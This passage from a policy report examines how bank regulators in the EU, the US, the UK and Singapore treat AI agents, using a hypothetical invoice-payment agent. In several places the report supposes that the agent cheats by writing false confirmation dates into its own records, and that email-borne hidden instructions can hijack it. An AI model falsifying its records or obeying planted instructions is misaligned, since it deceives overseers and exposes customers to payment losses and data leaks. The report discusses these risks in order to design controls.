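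DORA requires firms to test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select larger firms for "threat-led" tests, normally every three years, in which specialists imitate real attackers on live systems. These tests would be a good way to check whether an attacker could take over the invoice agent by email. They are less likely to reveal that the agent cheats when nobody is attacking it. The annual tests can cover that too, but only if the bank thinks to include it.

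Firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and plan how to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. The contracts must require the supplier to help during an incident and, if it supports a critical function, to allow inspections. A bank that buys its invoice agent from a small software company may get these terms more easily from that company than from the developer of the AI model the agent uses. European authorities can also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical, which helps when a supplier is too powerful for one bank to question.

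### What model validation assumes

A bank still can't tell from a supplier's inspection records whether the agent makes good decisions. Banks have traditionally relied on model validators for that, who check whether a model works as expected and where it is likely to fail.

From 2011 until April 2026, the main American guidance on model risk was a joint letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other federal regulators, replaced it. Under the new guidance, validators assess a model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. They should also have enough expertise, independence and standing to get a bad model changed.

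This works well for a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The model produces one kind of number, and after a year the bank can compare its predictions with records of actual defaults, which the model doesn't write.

The invoice agent writes its own records, so a false confirmation date would look like a success to a validator. The validator needs evidence that the agent can't alter, such as a phone call to the customer.

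An agent's result also depends on a chain of steps. If a job takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, about 18% of jobs would contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. Agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the share of jobs that end badly may be much lower. A validator can measure that share only by testing whole jobs.

Giving the invoice agent a tool for editing customer records would make it far more dangerous without changing the model. The Federal Reserve advises extra analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, and a bank could sensibly do the same for every new tool. It would then validate the model, instructions, tools and permissions together, and validate them again whenever any of them changed.

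### The American position on agents

In April, the three American agencies used a footnote to exclude generative and agentic AI from the revised guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

The invoice agent might have fallen outside the guidance anyway, because it produces messages and payment requests rather than quantitative estimates. The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into such estimates. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes this definition as narrower than the 2011 one. If the agent consults a conventional fraud score before paying, the guidance covers the score but not what the agent does with it.

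The Bank of England defines a model more broadly. Its 2023 principles on model risk include systems with qualitative output, so they could apply to an agent's written decisions as well as to numerical scores.

Banks must still manage agents despite the American exclusion, and the same footnote leaves them to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. Even where it applies, the guidance is weak. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

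In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised that a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, would come "in the near future". The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, has also called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

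PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The OCC then filled part of the federal gap on 4 November, when it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the US government's new official term for all AI. The OCC (2026) explains in the framework itself that the document is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest.

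Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. By this measure the invoice agent would be high risk, because it can queue payments.

The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, human control, testing, suppliers and resilience. For the invoice agent, an examiner might first ask for a written list of the actions it may take, then for evidence that the payment system blocks all others. The framework covers both "misuse" and "failure", so the bank would have to answer for the agent whether it was hijacked or made a mistake.

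However, these are considerations for examiners, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) advises clients that the considerations create no supervisory expectations for banks. Only one of the three agencies, the OCC, has issued them. An American bank with an invoice agent now has a good idea of what an OCC examiner may ask, but it still has no federal guidance on how to validate the agent.

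### Who answers for a supplier's agent

Singapore's guidelines on third-party AI are firmer. Issued by MAS in October, they hold financial institutions accountable for the AI used in the services they deliver, even if another company developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that rented the invoice agent would therefore still be accountable if the agent leaked data.

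Firms have time to prepare for the Monetary Authority of Singapore's AI risk management guidelines, as some sections take effect in October 2027 and others a year later (Tan, 2026, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*).

Holding the bank accountable is sensible because it chooses what the agent can reach. The software company may have built a model that follows hidden instructions too readily, but the bank gave it the credentials to make payments. However, a bank can be accountable for things it can't inspect. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that suppliers may withhold the code, data or methods behind a model, but still advises banks to validate what they buy. A bank can at least test an agent by running its own invoices through the product and watching what it does.

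Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence. The business unit that takes a risk manages it, a separate risk and compliance function sets limits and challenges the business, and internal audit checks whether both are doing their jobs.

The payments department should be the first line of defence for the invoice agent, because it set the two-day target and knows what a real confirmation looks like. The technology team that installed the agent can keep it running but has no authority to change the target. If a bank gives the agent to that team, as many will be tempted to do, nobody will be responsible for the most likely cause of cheating.

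The danger in the second line is that validators test the model, security staff check the credentials and supplier managers review the contract, but nobody checks whether the date field can release a payment on its own. One of them should be responsible for the whole path from email to payment. If the payments department uses an AI monitor, the second line should test that too, because a monitor that the first line configures is part of the first line.

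### Who bears a customer's loss

Payment law and the customer's contract, rather than these risk frameworks, mainly determine whether a customer gets lost money back. What went wrong inside the agent matters only indirectly.

British banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day. If the agent paid the printing firm's supposed new account without a real confirmation, the bank would struggle to show that the customer had authorised the payment. The date in the confirmation field would be poor evidence, because the bank's own agent put it there. But the contract might give the bank broad authority to pay invoices for the customer, and larger companies can agree to weaker protection than the law gives consumers and very small businesses.

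A different rule applies if a criminal tricks the customer into confirming the account. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities. A company with 60 employees would not be covered and might lose the whole £4,800.

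After a refund, the bank can try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but thieves are usually out of reach and software contracts often cap the liability of the agent's supplier. If the cap were a year's fees of £200,000, the bank would bear at least £2.1 million of the £2.3 million loss. Refund rules therefore give banks a strong financial reason to limit their agents' access, despite gaps in the model-risk guidance.

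Leaks are worse for customers. A bank can refund a payment in full, but compensation for lost privacy usually depends on proving harm.

Customers who use their own agents have the least certainty about refunds. The MAS chief has advised customers not to give such agents their login details, The Straits Times reported. Those who do so anyway may find it harder to claim a refund. Under British law, a customer can lose the right to a refund through gross negligence, but a court would find it hard to decide whether sharing a password with a popular, well-reviewed agent is grossly negligent.

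### Do agents need rules of their own?

Some people think supervisors already have most of what they need. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners have tools they can use to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance did not set rules. The OCC similarly tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

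Applying existing rules to agents has several advantages. The Basel definition, DORA's reporting rules and British refund rules all work for agents because they are based on the harm rather than the technology that caused it. A rule written for one kind of agent could be out of date within a year, and a separate rulebook might encourage a bank to leave oversight of its agents to an AI committee that knows little about payments.

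A related objection is that the burden of broad AI guidance outweighs its benefits. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for about 150 financial firms in Asia, argued in its January response to the MAS draft that the draft could impose full AI governance on low-risk internal tools, such as ones that detect anomalies. It also opposed a compulsory AI committee and asked MAS to rely on its existing technology-risk and outsourcing rules.

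ASIFMA's members would have to pay for compliance, so its view of the burden is not neutral, but some of its points are good. It noted that the draft did not make clear whether several agents on one underlying system need separate entries in a bank's inventory. A bank with 200 identical invoice agents would waste time making separate entries. It could instead use one entry for each distinct set of instructions and permissions, and keep the 200 identifiers in its access system.

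ASIFMA's proposal on suppliers is harder to accept. Most of its members wanted the guidelines to cover AI that a firm buys, but not AI that a supplier uses in its own work. If the bank hires a bookkeeping company to check invoices, and the company gives the job to an agent without telling the bank, the same customer records are at risk as if the bank had bought the agent itself. ASIFMA is right that no bank can run full tests on every supplier's software, but the bank can ask the few suppliers that handle confidential records or payments whether they use agents. The final guidelines appear to go further than ASIFMA wanted, at least on accountability.

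MAS accepted the general argument for proportionality. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines apply to all institutions and all AI technologies, but let firms tailor their approach to their risks.

Others want rules specifically for agents. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September, American state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had left agents out of their guidance that year. The OCC's November framework weakened that complaint, but only for the banks the OCC supervises. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful, Tan reports. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) reports that MAS has also been developing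 safeguards for agents with the industry since at least July.

ASIFMA made one of the better arguments for such guidance when it complained that the MAS draft mentioned agents but still seemed to rely on assumptions from traditional machine learning. ASIFMA concluded that supervisors should stick to broad principles, because detailed rules become outdated quickly. But a principle of proportionate validation isn't much help to a validator who has to approve the invoice agent next month.

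There is a fairly strong case for a short supplement to the existing frameworks, but little case for a whole new one. Supervisors could use the supplement to tell banks to validate an agent together with its tools, test it with records it can't alter, and log cases where an agent breaks rules without an attacker's involvement as a separate cause of loss. They could also use it to settle who pays when a customer's agent exceeds its instructions, since banks and customers can't easily agree on this after the money has gone. A bank that deploys an invoice agent before the 2027 consultation can adopt the first three measures without a supervisor's permission.
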